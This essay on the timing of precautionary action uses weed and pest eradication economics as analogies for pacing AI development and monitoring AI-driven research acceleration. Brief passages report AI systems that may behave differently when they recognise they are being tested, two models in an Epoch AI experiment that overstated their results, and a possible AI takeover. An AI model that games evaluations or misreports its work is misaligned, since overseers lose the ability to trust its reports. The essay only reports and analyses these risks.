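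A later paper, *Predicting future damage costs of non-native species* (Ahmed, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2025), applies a related model to five introduced mammals in Japan and finds that costs surge 40 to 80 years after a species is first recorded. But the total damage it projects up to 2050 ranges from US$0.43 million for the small Indian mongoose to US$88 million for the masked palm civet. On these figures, a US$10 million campaign might pay for itself against the civet but could not do so against the mongoose, however early it began. The figures cover only economic damage, so someone who wanted to protect native wildlife from the mongoose might still think the campaign worth the money.

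### The grey squirrel in Italy

People brought the American grey squirrel to Italy in 1948 (Genovesi, 2000, *The grey squirrel in Italy*). It strips bark from trees and displaces the native red squirrel. By 1990 it occupied about 220 square kilometres of Piedmont, in the north-west, and red squirrels had disappeared from much of that area.

In 1997, Italy's National Wildlife Institute and the University of Turin drew up a plan to eradicate the grey squirrel from the country (Bertolino and Genovesi, 2003, *Spread and attempted eradication of the grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Italy*). They began in May with a trial at Racconigi, near Turin, where two people took eight days to remove 188 of the 300 to 350 squirrels in a 70-hectare wood. In June, animal rights groups took the institute to court and the work stopped. The institute was acquitted in July 2000, but by then the squirrel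 had spread so far that Bertolino and Genovesi no longer considered eradication practical.

The squirrel's range in Piedmont had reached 880 square kilometres by the winter of 1999–2000. Assuming it had grown at a constant rate since 1990, it covered roughly 600 square kilometres when the trial stopped and grew by nearly half during the dispute.

It is less clear that the lawsuit decided the outcome, because the chance of eradication may already have been shrinking before the delay. Most campaigns against other kinds of pest have failed at a fraction of 600 square kilometres (60,000 hectares), although British trappers cleared the coypu from a far larger area. The trial showed that traps work in one wood, but nobody had shown that trappers could clear the whole region. Genovesi worked for the institute that the campaigners sued, so he was not a neutral judge of the lawsuit's effect.

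The three years were lost because campaigners objected to the killing, not because the grey squirrel's effects were in doubt. It had already displaced red squirrels in Britain and Piedmont. Trappers in a Genoa park later sterilised grey squirrels instead, and four people took 60 days to remove as many as two people had removed in eight days at Racconigi. If everyone worked every day, that is 15 times the labour. Working in a city park may explain some of the difference, but a method the public will accept can require much more labour than the most efficient one.

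By 2010 the grey squirrel occupied about 2,000 square kilometres of Piedmont. In *Predicting the spread of the American grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Europe*, Bertolino (2008) considered its arrival in France and Switzerland inevitable. Removing two of Italy's three populations would probably postpone the invasion of Switzerland, but not of France.

### How likely harm must be to justify acting now

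The mosquito and the squirrel were both known to be harmful. With most new arrivals, managers have to choose before they know.

Take an invented species that will cause harm worth 50 if it turns out to be harmful and nobody stops it. Removing it now costs 1 and works 90% of the time. If managers wait a year, they will find out whether it is harmful and can leave it alone if it isn't. If it is, removal will then cost 4 and work only 50% of the time. Let p be the chance that the species is harmful. The expected costs are:

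- Acting now: 1 + p × 10% × 50 = 1 + 5p
- Waiting: p × (4 + 50% × 50) = 29p

Acting now is cheaper if 1 + 5p is less than 29p, so p must be above 1/24, or about 4%. If removal now costs 10 instead of 1, p must be above 10/24, or about 42%.

When early action is cheap, managers should expect most of their targets to be harmless. If they remove every species with a 5% chance of harm, 19 out of 20 removals will be unnecessary, but the policy will still save money on average. When early action is expensive, the same policy wastes a lot of money. Managers also have to count side effects, such as the wildlife that insecticides killed in the fire ant campaign, and any benefits that people give up.

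The result also depends on the chance that removal succeeds after a year's wait. The table varies that chance and keeps the other figures the same.

| Chance that later removal succeeds | Chance of harm that justifies acting now, if it costs 1 | The same, if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | None: waiting is always cheaper |
| 50% | 4% | 42% |
| 20% | 3% | 26% |

Much of the dispute between people who would act early and people who would wait is about how well a later response would work. Someone who thinks it would work nearly as well as an early one can reasonably ask for much stronger evidence before acting, even if both sides agree on how likely and how bad the harm is.

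Managers can also prepare. Suppose that spending 0.5 now on equipment, legal powers and training would raise the later chance of success from 50% to 80%. The expected cost of preparing and then waiting is 0.5 + p × (4 + 20% × 50), or 0.5 + 14p. This is better than simply waiting if p is above about 3%. If removal now costs 1, preparing is the best choice only when p is between about 3% and 6%; above that, managers should act at once. If removal now costs 10, preparing beats acting now at every value of p. The argument for contingency plans is therefore strongest where early action is expensive and the plan would improve the response.

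These calculations are for a case where harm becomes clear after exactly one year and little of it happens before then. The expected loss from waiting is higher if managers might miss the harm. The calculations also count a 2% chance of losing 50 as equal to a certain loss of 1. That is reasonable for a government that manages hundreds of weeds, but not for a loss that nobody could recover from.

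Nobody has reliable figures to put into the formula for AI, but it can still help people make decisions with rough estimates. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of harm is above 4%, someone who puts the chance at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% can agree to take it. They would disagree about a measure that costs ten times as much.

### The value of keeping a decision open

Economists analyse this kind of choice with real options theory, which they adapted from finance. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a costly, hard-to-reverse decision later. People who commit their money today give up the valuable chance to decide later with better information.

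A project can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be worth postponing. Suppose that removing the invented species now costs 10 and the chance of harm is 30%. Acting now has an expected cost of 11.5 and never acting has an expected cost of 15, so a manager who compared only those two options would act now. But waiting a year and then deciding has an expected cost of only 8.7.

In 2013 Charles Sims and David Finnoff used this method to work out when "wait and see" is justified for a spreading invader. In their model, a government can pay for a policy that slows, stops or reverses the spread, but it doesn't know how fast the invader will move or whether the policy will be worth the money. It compares the expected cost of starting now with the expected cost of waiting, with the option to start later. This comparison gives a threshold for how far the invader must spread before the government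 should act.

Sims, Finnoff and Shogren (2016), in *Bioeconomics of invasive species*, applied the model to the spread of five invasive species: the muskrat, the Japanese beetle, the cereal leaf beetle and two Asian carp. To isolate the effect of spread, they gave each species the same invented starting range of half a kilometre and starting damage of US$5,000. Damage grew faster than the range. At the estimated rates of spread, damage rose by an expected 1.8% a year for the Japanese beetle and 17.9% for the cereal leaf beetle.

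If the government can start the policy only once and can never cancel it, the government should wait before acting against the four species that spread slowly and fairly predictably, because they do little extra damage while it learns more. It should act against the Japanese beetle, for instance, once the beetle's range reaches about 350 kilometres. The cereal leaf beetle spreads so fast and so unpredictably that the government should act at once.

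In Sims and colleagues' model, when an invader spreads fast, the losses from waiting outweigh the benefit of learning more, even though uncertainty is normally a reason to wait.

If the government can cancel the policy and restart it later, it should act immediately against all five species, though usually with weaker measures. Sims and colleagues point out that most ways of controlling invaders can be at least partly cancelled. Exceptions include releasing a biological control agent and permanently separating two river systems. Sims and colleagues conclude that "wait and see" is hard to justify for most control measures. This suggests that people who worry about acting too soon should look for reversible measures before deciding to do nothing.

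Eradication campaigns usually become less effective as the invader spreads. The species comparison leaves this out, so it may understate the case for acting early.

### When both the damage and the spending are irreversible

Money spent on a dam or a barrier is gone even if the invader turns out to be harmless, while a lake that carp have colonised may never recover. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims and Finnoff (2016) explain that sunk costs favour waiting and irreversible damage favours acting. They report that the effect of sunk costs is often larger, and examine whether this still holds when the damage has an unknown tipping point. An earlier abstract by Sims adds political inflexibility to sunk costs, since a law that is hard to repeal also commits a government.

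Sims and Finnoff's earlier talk, *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (2014), describes two thresholds. The economic threshold is the point at which the expected damage justifies the sunk cost of acting, and the environmental threshold is the point at which the damage becomes irreversible. People can act in time if the invader reaches the economic threshold first. If it reaches the environmental threshold first, people who wait for the economic one will act too late to prevent irreversible damage.

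Suppose carp are moving up a river towards a lake. A barrier is worth its cost once the fish have covered 100 kilometres, and nobody can keep them out of the lake once they have covered 150. A government that waits for the 100-kilometre mark will build the barrier in time. But if the point of no return is at 60 kilometres, that government will always be too late. Sims and Finnoff applied this framework to the Asian carp that have spread north from the Mississippi and could reach the Great Lakes through the Illinois waterway.

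On this view, missing a window isn't always a mistake, since saving the lake may cost more than it is worth. But that conclusion depends on how accurately people value what they would lose. Cheaper or more easily reversed measures bring the economic threshold forward, so some damage that would otherwise have been inevitable can be avoided.

### Two economic models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have used similar reasoning to ask whether society should slow the adoption of AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster, and some of the sectors that switched will then be unable to switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to give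 up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

As time passes without a disaster, people in the model become more confident that none is coming. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if one is, it would arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year. After ten years without one, that chance falls to about 8%, and after 20 years to about 3%.

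A sector should switch to a new technology once the immediate gain outweighs the risk of being stuck with it if it proves harmful. So the sectors where misuse would do the least damage should go first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption should start slowly and speed up only when people are nearly sure no disaster is coming.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. Faster progress also makes the distant future so much richer that a short delay takes away only a small part of the total benefit.

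Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector. If it can't do that, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The case for delay depends heavily on how people learn about harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, and sooner with wider use. This assumption generally favours faster adoption.

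His model has two periods. Suppose full adoption of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that there is a 27% chance it also does damage of 4, and that people value the second period at 90% of the first. The expected result in the first period is 1 − 27% × 4, a loss of 0.08, so a planner who ignored learning would not adopt AI. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful, so the planner can stop if it is. There is a 73% chance that it isn't, in which case society gains 0.9 in the second period. The overall expected gain is about 0.58, so the planner should adopt AI everywhere at once.

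If adoption is irreversible, the planner's best choice with the same figures is to adopt AI at about 45% of full scale in the first period, accepting some risk of permanent damage in exchange for information. But if a laboratory could reveal the harm for certain during that period, the planner should wait for the result, which would give the same information without the expected loss of 0.08.

Which model fits better probably depends on the harm. Researchers can test whether an AI system helps novices make a weapon before the system is released, but they can't learn in a laboratory how AI will change the job market. Some tests give misleading results, particularly if the system recognises that it is being tested, so public use may reveal dangers that a laboratory misses. Learning from public use also requires the harm to be small enough to recover from. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses,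 misinformation and cybersecurity, which he considers similar to problems that people have faced before.

In other work, Gans finds that liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause, works better than advance restrictions in many situations. But liability can't do much about harm too large for any company to pay for.

Both models are about adopting AI, and neither covers when to stop a company from training a dangerous AI model. In both, harm comes from using the technology, so they leave out dangers that arise before anyone adopts it, such as the theft of an AI model's weights. They also measure harm in the same units as economic output, which Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge may not suit a threat to human existence.

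### Anthropic's six-week training delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model. It had planned to begin pretraining, the first main stage of training, in November, but postponed it for at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

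Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A six-week pause would use up almost half of a three-month lead. Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a forum post that quotes the announcement, asked whether the company might have been due to spend those weeks on later stages of training for its existing models anyway.

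The delay looks much smaller when measured by how long it postpones danger. In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used a model to estimate that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The company can continue its research during the six weeks, improving its methods and making up most of the lost time.

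That estimate doesn't show whether the delay was worthwhile, because it measures only time, and Anthropic's stated aim was to have better safeguards in place before the model exists. The six weeks may be worth a great deal if they prevent a theft of the weights, even if they barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive. But if the security work would have finished in time anyway, the company will have delayed for little benefit.

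Anthropic also announced a waiting period. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to research better models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days to begin with. A waiting period applies to every new model, so its effect builds up. Lifland gives these median delays:

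| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. These figures don't independently confirm Lifland's, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. They fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in an earlier essay.

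A larger delay would require companies to do less research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, and moving the rest to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an extremely rapid acceleration in AI progress by a year. They think even a year would probably be too little to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

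Amodei opposes a full pause because he thinks it would be infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would hold back benefits in fields such as medicine. Lifland answers that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause research as soon as possible and try to reach an agreement with China. If the talks failed, the country would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. In real options terms, the pause is partly reversible, because the United States could restart research but might not regain the lead it had lost.

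## How to tell that a window is closing

How long it is safe to wait depends on how long the window will stay open, which people have to judge when it may already be closing. Managers of weed eradication campaigns have had a lot of practice at this, because their campaigns often last ten years or more and governments review every few years whether to keep funding them.

### Branched broomrape in South Australia

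Branched broomrape is a weed that feeds on the roots of other plants. It shows above ground only when it flowers in spring, and its seeds are as fine as dust. In 1992 it turned up on farmland near Bowhill, in South Australia, and the state government fumigated the small area it knew about. PIRSA's *Branched Broomrape Eradication Program 1992-2011*, a history by the campaign's manager, records 16 known infestations in 1998–99, 116 by the spring of 1999, 236 a year later and 852 infested paddocks by the end of 2011.

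These numbers form a delimitation curve when plotted against time. Delimitation means finding the full extent of an infestation, and the curve should level off once crews have found nearly all of it. The broomrape curve was rising more slowly by 2011 but had not levelled off, since that year's survey still found 28 new paddocks.

The shape of the curve also depends on how hard people look. The 100 new broomrape sites recorded in the spring of 1999 reflected the first wide survey, not a few months of rapid spread. Surveyors realised that grazing and herbicides had been hiding the weed. A steep curve can mean that a species is spreading quickly or that people have only just started searching.

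Panetta and Lawes (2007), in *Evaluation of the Australian Branched Broomrape (Orobanche ramosa) Eradication Program*, concluded that crews were unlikely to find the full extent of the infestation unless the newly found area fell by at least half each year, on average. If crews found 400 hectares this year and the newly found area halved each year, they would have another 400 hectares to find, and the yearly find would drop below one hectare in nine years. If it fell by only 20% a year, they would have another 1,600 hectares to find, and the yearly find would take 27 years to drop below one hectare.

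### The eradograph

Finding a weed is only half the work, so Panetta and Lawes plotted a measure of new finds against a measure of clearance, the average time since anyone last saw the weed at each known site. They called the graph an eradograph. Burgman, McCarthy and colleagues (2013), in *Improving decisions for invasive species management*, a team that included Panetta, found a flaw in it. The formula for new finds mixed hectares with the logarithm of hectares, so nobody could say what its values meant. They replaced it with

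D = area newly found / area searched

If crews search 5,000 hectares and find 100 newly infested, D is 2%. If they search 10,000 hectares the next year and find 120, D falls to 1.2%, even though they found more weed. Burgman and colleagues measure clearance by subtracting the average time since the last sighting from the time a site must stay clear before managers count it as eradicated. The broomrape campaign required 12 clear years, so an average of four years since the last sighting would give a measure of eight. Managers plot each measure against the total area ever infested. If D is rising, they probably need to search more, and if the clearance measure is rising, they need to kill more of the weed.

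Both measures can mislead. If a site must stay clear for six years, two sites that have each been clear for seven years both pass, but their average is the same as that of one site clear for 14 years and another where the weed is growing today. D also falls if crews search land where the weed was never likely to grow, so Burgman and colleagues suggest giving such land less weight. More generally, Panetta and Brooks (2008) argue in *Evaluating progress in weed eradication programs* that any measure of progress is only as good as the searching behind it. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* reviews 111 campaigns, and misjudging how far the weed had spread was a major problem in those that were abandoned.

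A losing campaign can look almost stable at first. Burgman and colleagues imagine a weed that covers 100 hectares and doubles every year, while crews clear 90 hectares a year. If the weed doubles before each year's treatment, it will cover 110 hectares after one year, then 130, 170, 250 and 410. The first year's growth of 10% might look like near success. Crews who could clear 110 hectares a year would reduce the weed to 90 hectares, then 70, then 30, and finish in the fourth year.

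By 2008, nobody had seen broomrape for at least a year on 78% of the infested area, but infestations often came back from buried seed. *Estimating and influencing the duration of weed eradication programmes* (Panetta, Cacho and colleagues, 2011) used the rates at which plants stopped appearing at sites and later came back to estimate how long eradication would take. It estimated an average of another 62 years for broomrape, even assuming crews would find no more infestations, and 248 years for chromolaena, a tropical shrub in Queensland.

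Official reviewers were slow to see the problem. Independent reviewers judged eradication feasible in 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2008, according to the National Steering Committee for Branched Broomrape's *Transition to Management Plan for Branched Broomrape* (2012). In 2011 a fifth panel, which included Panetta, decided that it was not feasible with the money available, partly because the seeds could survive for decades. At one test site, nearly as many seeds were alive after four years as at the start. The campaign had cost about A$42 million.

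The failure did less damage than people had feared. In 2011 a genetic study identified the weed as a less aggressive relative of the species officials thought they were fighting. Nobody ever observed significant crop losses, and by 2022 nobody had found the weed elsewhere in the state. An eradograph doesn't measure harm, so it can show that a window is closing but not whether missing it would do much damage.

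### When to stop searching

Once crews stop finding a species, managers have to decide when to stop looking. Many use a rule of thumb, such as two years without a sighting for animals or three to five for weeds. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) proposed stopping when the expected cost of another survey exceeds its expected benefit.

As a simplified example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a weed has survived. A survey costs $20,000 and would find a surviving weed 60% of the time, and a false declaration of success would cost $2 million. The first survey is worth 10% × 60% × $2 million, or $120,000, so managers should carry it out. Each survey that finds nothing makes survival less likely, so the value of the next one falls to about $51,000, then $21,000, then $8,000. Managers should therefore stop after three surveys. If a false declaration cost only $200,000,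 even the first survey would not be worth the money.

Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, review ways to calculate how sure managers can be that a species has gone. If P is their confidence before the search and S is the chance that the search would have found a survivor, their confidence after finding nothing is

P / (P + (1 − P)(1 − S))

If managers are 90% confident that a species is gone and a search then finds nothing, the search must have had a 53% chance of finding a survivor to make them 95% confident, and a 91% chance to make them 99% confident. If they start at 50%, even a search with a 90% chance leaves them only 91% confident. A search that finds nothing therefore leaves managers less confident after a careless campaign than after a thorough one. When nobody knows how likely searchers are to find a survivor, *Using sighting records to declare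 eradication of an invasive species* (Rout, Salomon and McCarthy, 2009) estimates the chance that the species survives from the pattern of past sightings.

Ramsey and colleagues also warn about combining separate results. If managers declare ten zones clear with 95% confidence in each, there is a 40% chance that at least one declaration is wrong. A company that concludes, with the same confidence, that an AI model lacks each of ten dangerous capabilities has the same chance of being wrong about at least one, if the errors are independent.

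### Time left and time needed

A window is closing when the time left for an action to work approaches the time people need to decide on it and carry it out. *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication of an alien plant* (Galera et al., 2022) lists 24 factors that affect eradication. This comparison depends mainly on two of them, knowledge of where the infestations are and reaction time.

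If a species covers an area A, doubles every T years, and becomes too widespread to clear at an area R, the time left is

T × log₂(R/A)

A weed that covers 100 hectares and doubles every two years will reach 1,000 hectares in about 6.6 years. If crews need three years to mobilise, the government has about 3.6 years to decide whether to send them. The table shows how easily the government can lose that time.

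| Situation | Time left | Time to decide, if mobilising takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hectares, doubling every two years | 6.6 years | 3.6 years |
| The same, but the weed really covers 200 hectares | 4.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 100 hectares, doubling every year | 3.3 years | 4 months |
| 200 hectares, doubling every year | 2.3 years | None: already 8 months too late |

If a survey misses half of an infestation, the window always closes one doubling time earlier than estimated. The 1,000-hectare figure is also only a rough guide, so a government should treat the estimate as a range.

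### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, it leaves less time for every other response, while laws and inspections take as long as before. The most detailed outside evidence about one company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

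METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's best estimate, based on an index that combines many tests, was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

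Suppose a dangerous capability was four years away at the old pace and a government needs two years to prepare, which left it two years to spare. At 1.9 times the old pace, the capability is 2.1 years away and the government has about five weeks to spare. At 1.5 times, it has eight months to spare. At 2.8 times, even if it starts now, it will finish preparing seven months after the capability arrives.

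Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, but its public statement was more cautious. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

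The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for AI research at a doubling of the pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company can meet the threshold by expecting that pace, without having observed it, as long as AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thought the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

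The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so measurement alone couldn't have settled whether the pace had doubled. A company that waits until the whole interval is above two will act late, but if it acts as soon as any of the interval is above two, it will sometimes act when the pace hasn't doubled. Outsiders can't easily judge which mistake is more likely here, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

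Cruder measures are even less reliable. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. Another popular measure is the volume of code. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, tried to use it to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, but some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, then even instant coding can only double their output. A much larger rise in code suggests that people are also writing code they would not have bothered with before. One reader commented on Kwa's post that their team now tested more product ideas but found good ones about as often.

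Two other findings from October 2026 suggest less acceleration. Google DeepMind said that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. It credited more compute and organisational investment for an unusually strong new model, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But a month later, DeepMind's chief said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results.

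These findings and METR's can both be true. A model may be poor at inventing methods and still save researchers months of programming and testing. Progress may also have sped up at one company and not at another. Together, the findings make it fairly likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but they don't show that the whole industry has doubled its pace or that AI can do the research alone.

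The evidence may also get worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### Other signs, and how long responses take

The remaining signs concern the spread of AI, people's dependence on it and the number of parties that would have to agree to any limit. Dependence is the hardest to measure, but AI companies' revenue is a rough proxy, since customers who pay more for AI will probably object more if a government restricts it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eight-fold a year in 2026.

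That apparent acceleration may come mostly from adding companies together. OpenAI had been growing three- to four-fold a year and Anthropic ten-fold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share increased. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows ten-fold every year. Neither company's growth rate changes, but their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

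Barnett thinks an agreement could still be built around two parties, the United States and China, which dominate AI development and could bring in their allies. Such an agreement would become harder to build if leading developers appeared in more countries or if fewer states sided with either power.

The table pairs each sign with a response. The responses and false alarms are inferences from the evidence in this and earlier sections.

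| Sign | Latest value | Response to compare it with | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | About 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic | Independent audits, which start in Illinois in 2028 | Models tuned to the tests, or a one-off increase in compute |
| Open-weight models catch up | About four months behind, and four to seven months for hacking | Repairs, which take an hour for a simple website and far longer for a water utility | A model that matches the leaders on tests but not in real work |
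| Untracked chips accumulate | About 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | Finding those chips, and building location reports into new ones | Chips in commercial data centres that inspectors could find |
| People come to depend on AI | Revenue growing eight-fold a year | Arranging for existing models to keep running under any limit | One fast-growing company taking a larger share of the total |
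| More parties reach the frontier | Two dominant states | An inspection treaty, which could take many years | A newcomer that only copies other developers' models |

The false alarm in the first row is a real possibility. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have trained that model with an unusually large amount of compute, in which case later models would return to a slower trend. It also suggests that the company may optimise for its own tests. METR's finding about compute counts against the first explanation, at least for the longer period it studied. Optimisation for tests is harder to rule out, though METR also considered the possibility that other companies tune their models to tests more than Anthropic does.

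Legal responses are slow compared with any of these signs. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits begin in 2028, about 18 months after the signing, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If Anthropic keeps working at 1.9 times its earlier pace, in those 18 months it will make progress that would once have taken nearly three years. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act. Governments can act much faster in an emergency, as Darwin's did with the mussel, but officials there already knew what they had to kill and where it was.

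No row of the table has a threshold like the 1,000-hectare rule, because nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many. The signs can therefore show that a window is narrowing and that a response is slow compared with the change it addresses, but not when the window will close.

### Acting without a reliable warning

The central difficulty, Barnett argues, is that there are "no reliable indicators before a point of no return", so people may learn where the threshold was only after passing it. Nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, or measure whether it could set off dangerous AI development by itself. He therefore wants governments to act early to keep their options open instead of waiting for clearer signals.

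Nobody can locate the threshold, but an uncertain threshold doesn't always make the date very uncertain. Suppose experts disagree ten-fold about how far the compute needed to train a dangerous model must fall before someone could train one on unmonitored chips. Barnett cites a range of three-fold to 60-fold a year for how fast that requirement falls. At three-fold, the experts would disagree about the date by 2.1 years, and at 60-fold by about seven months. The faster the requirement falls, the less the exact threshold affects the date. This works only for quantities that people can measure and extrapolate, such as compute or numbers of chips, and not for the abilities of a model that nobody has trained yet.

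A government can add a safety margin for measurable quantities by planning for the pessimistic end of the range. In the example of the capability four years away, that means assuming progress at 2.8 times the old pace and starting at once. If the true figure is 1.5, the government will be ready about eight months earlier than necessary. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the preparation costs.

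A government can also act on rates of change, before a quantity reaches a set level. Rates give earlier warning, as they did when Panetta and Lawes worked out how fast new finds of broomrape had to fall. But they also produce more false alarms, because a wider search or a change in the mix of companies can look like acceleration. A government that relies on rates should have at least two measures with different weaknesses, such as test scores and direct observation of how long research projects take.

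Acting early regardless of the signs makes most sense for cheap measures. Barnett proposes requiring AI companies to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips. Governments might also station inspectors permanently at the companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants. These measures would give governments better signs to act on, so they are worth adopting even if the current signs are poor.

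His argument is weaker as a case for expensive restrictions. If a government can never trust any sign, it has as much reason to halt AI development in one year as in another, and it would have had nearly as much ten years ago. To choose a date, it needs at least a rough estimate of how fast the danger is approaching.

Acting quickly is also not enough on its own. In 1992, South Australia immediately fumigated all the broomrape it knew about. Over the next seven years, people found another 22 infestations within 15 kilometres, but governments did not pay for a wide survey until 1999. An earlier survey might have found the weed while there was still little enough to fumigate.
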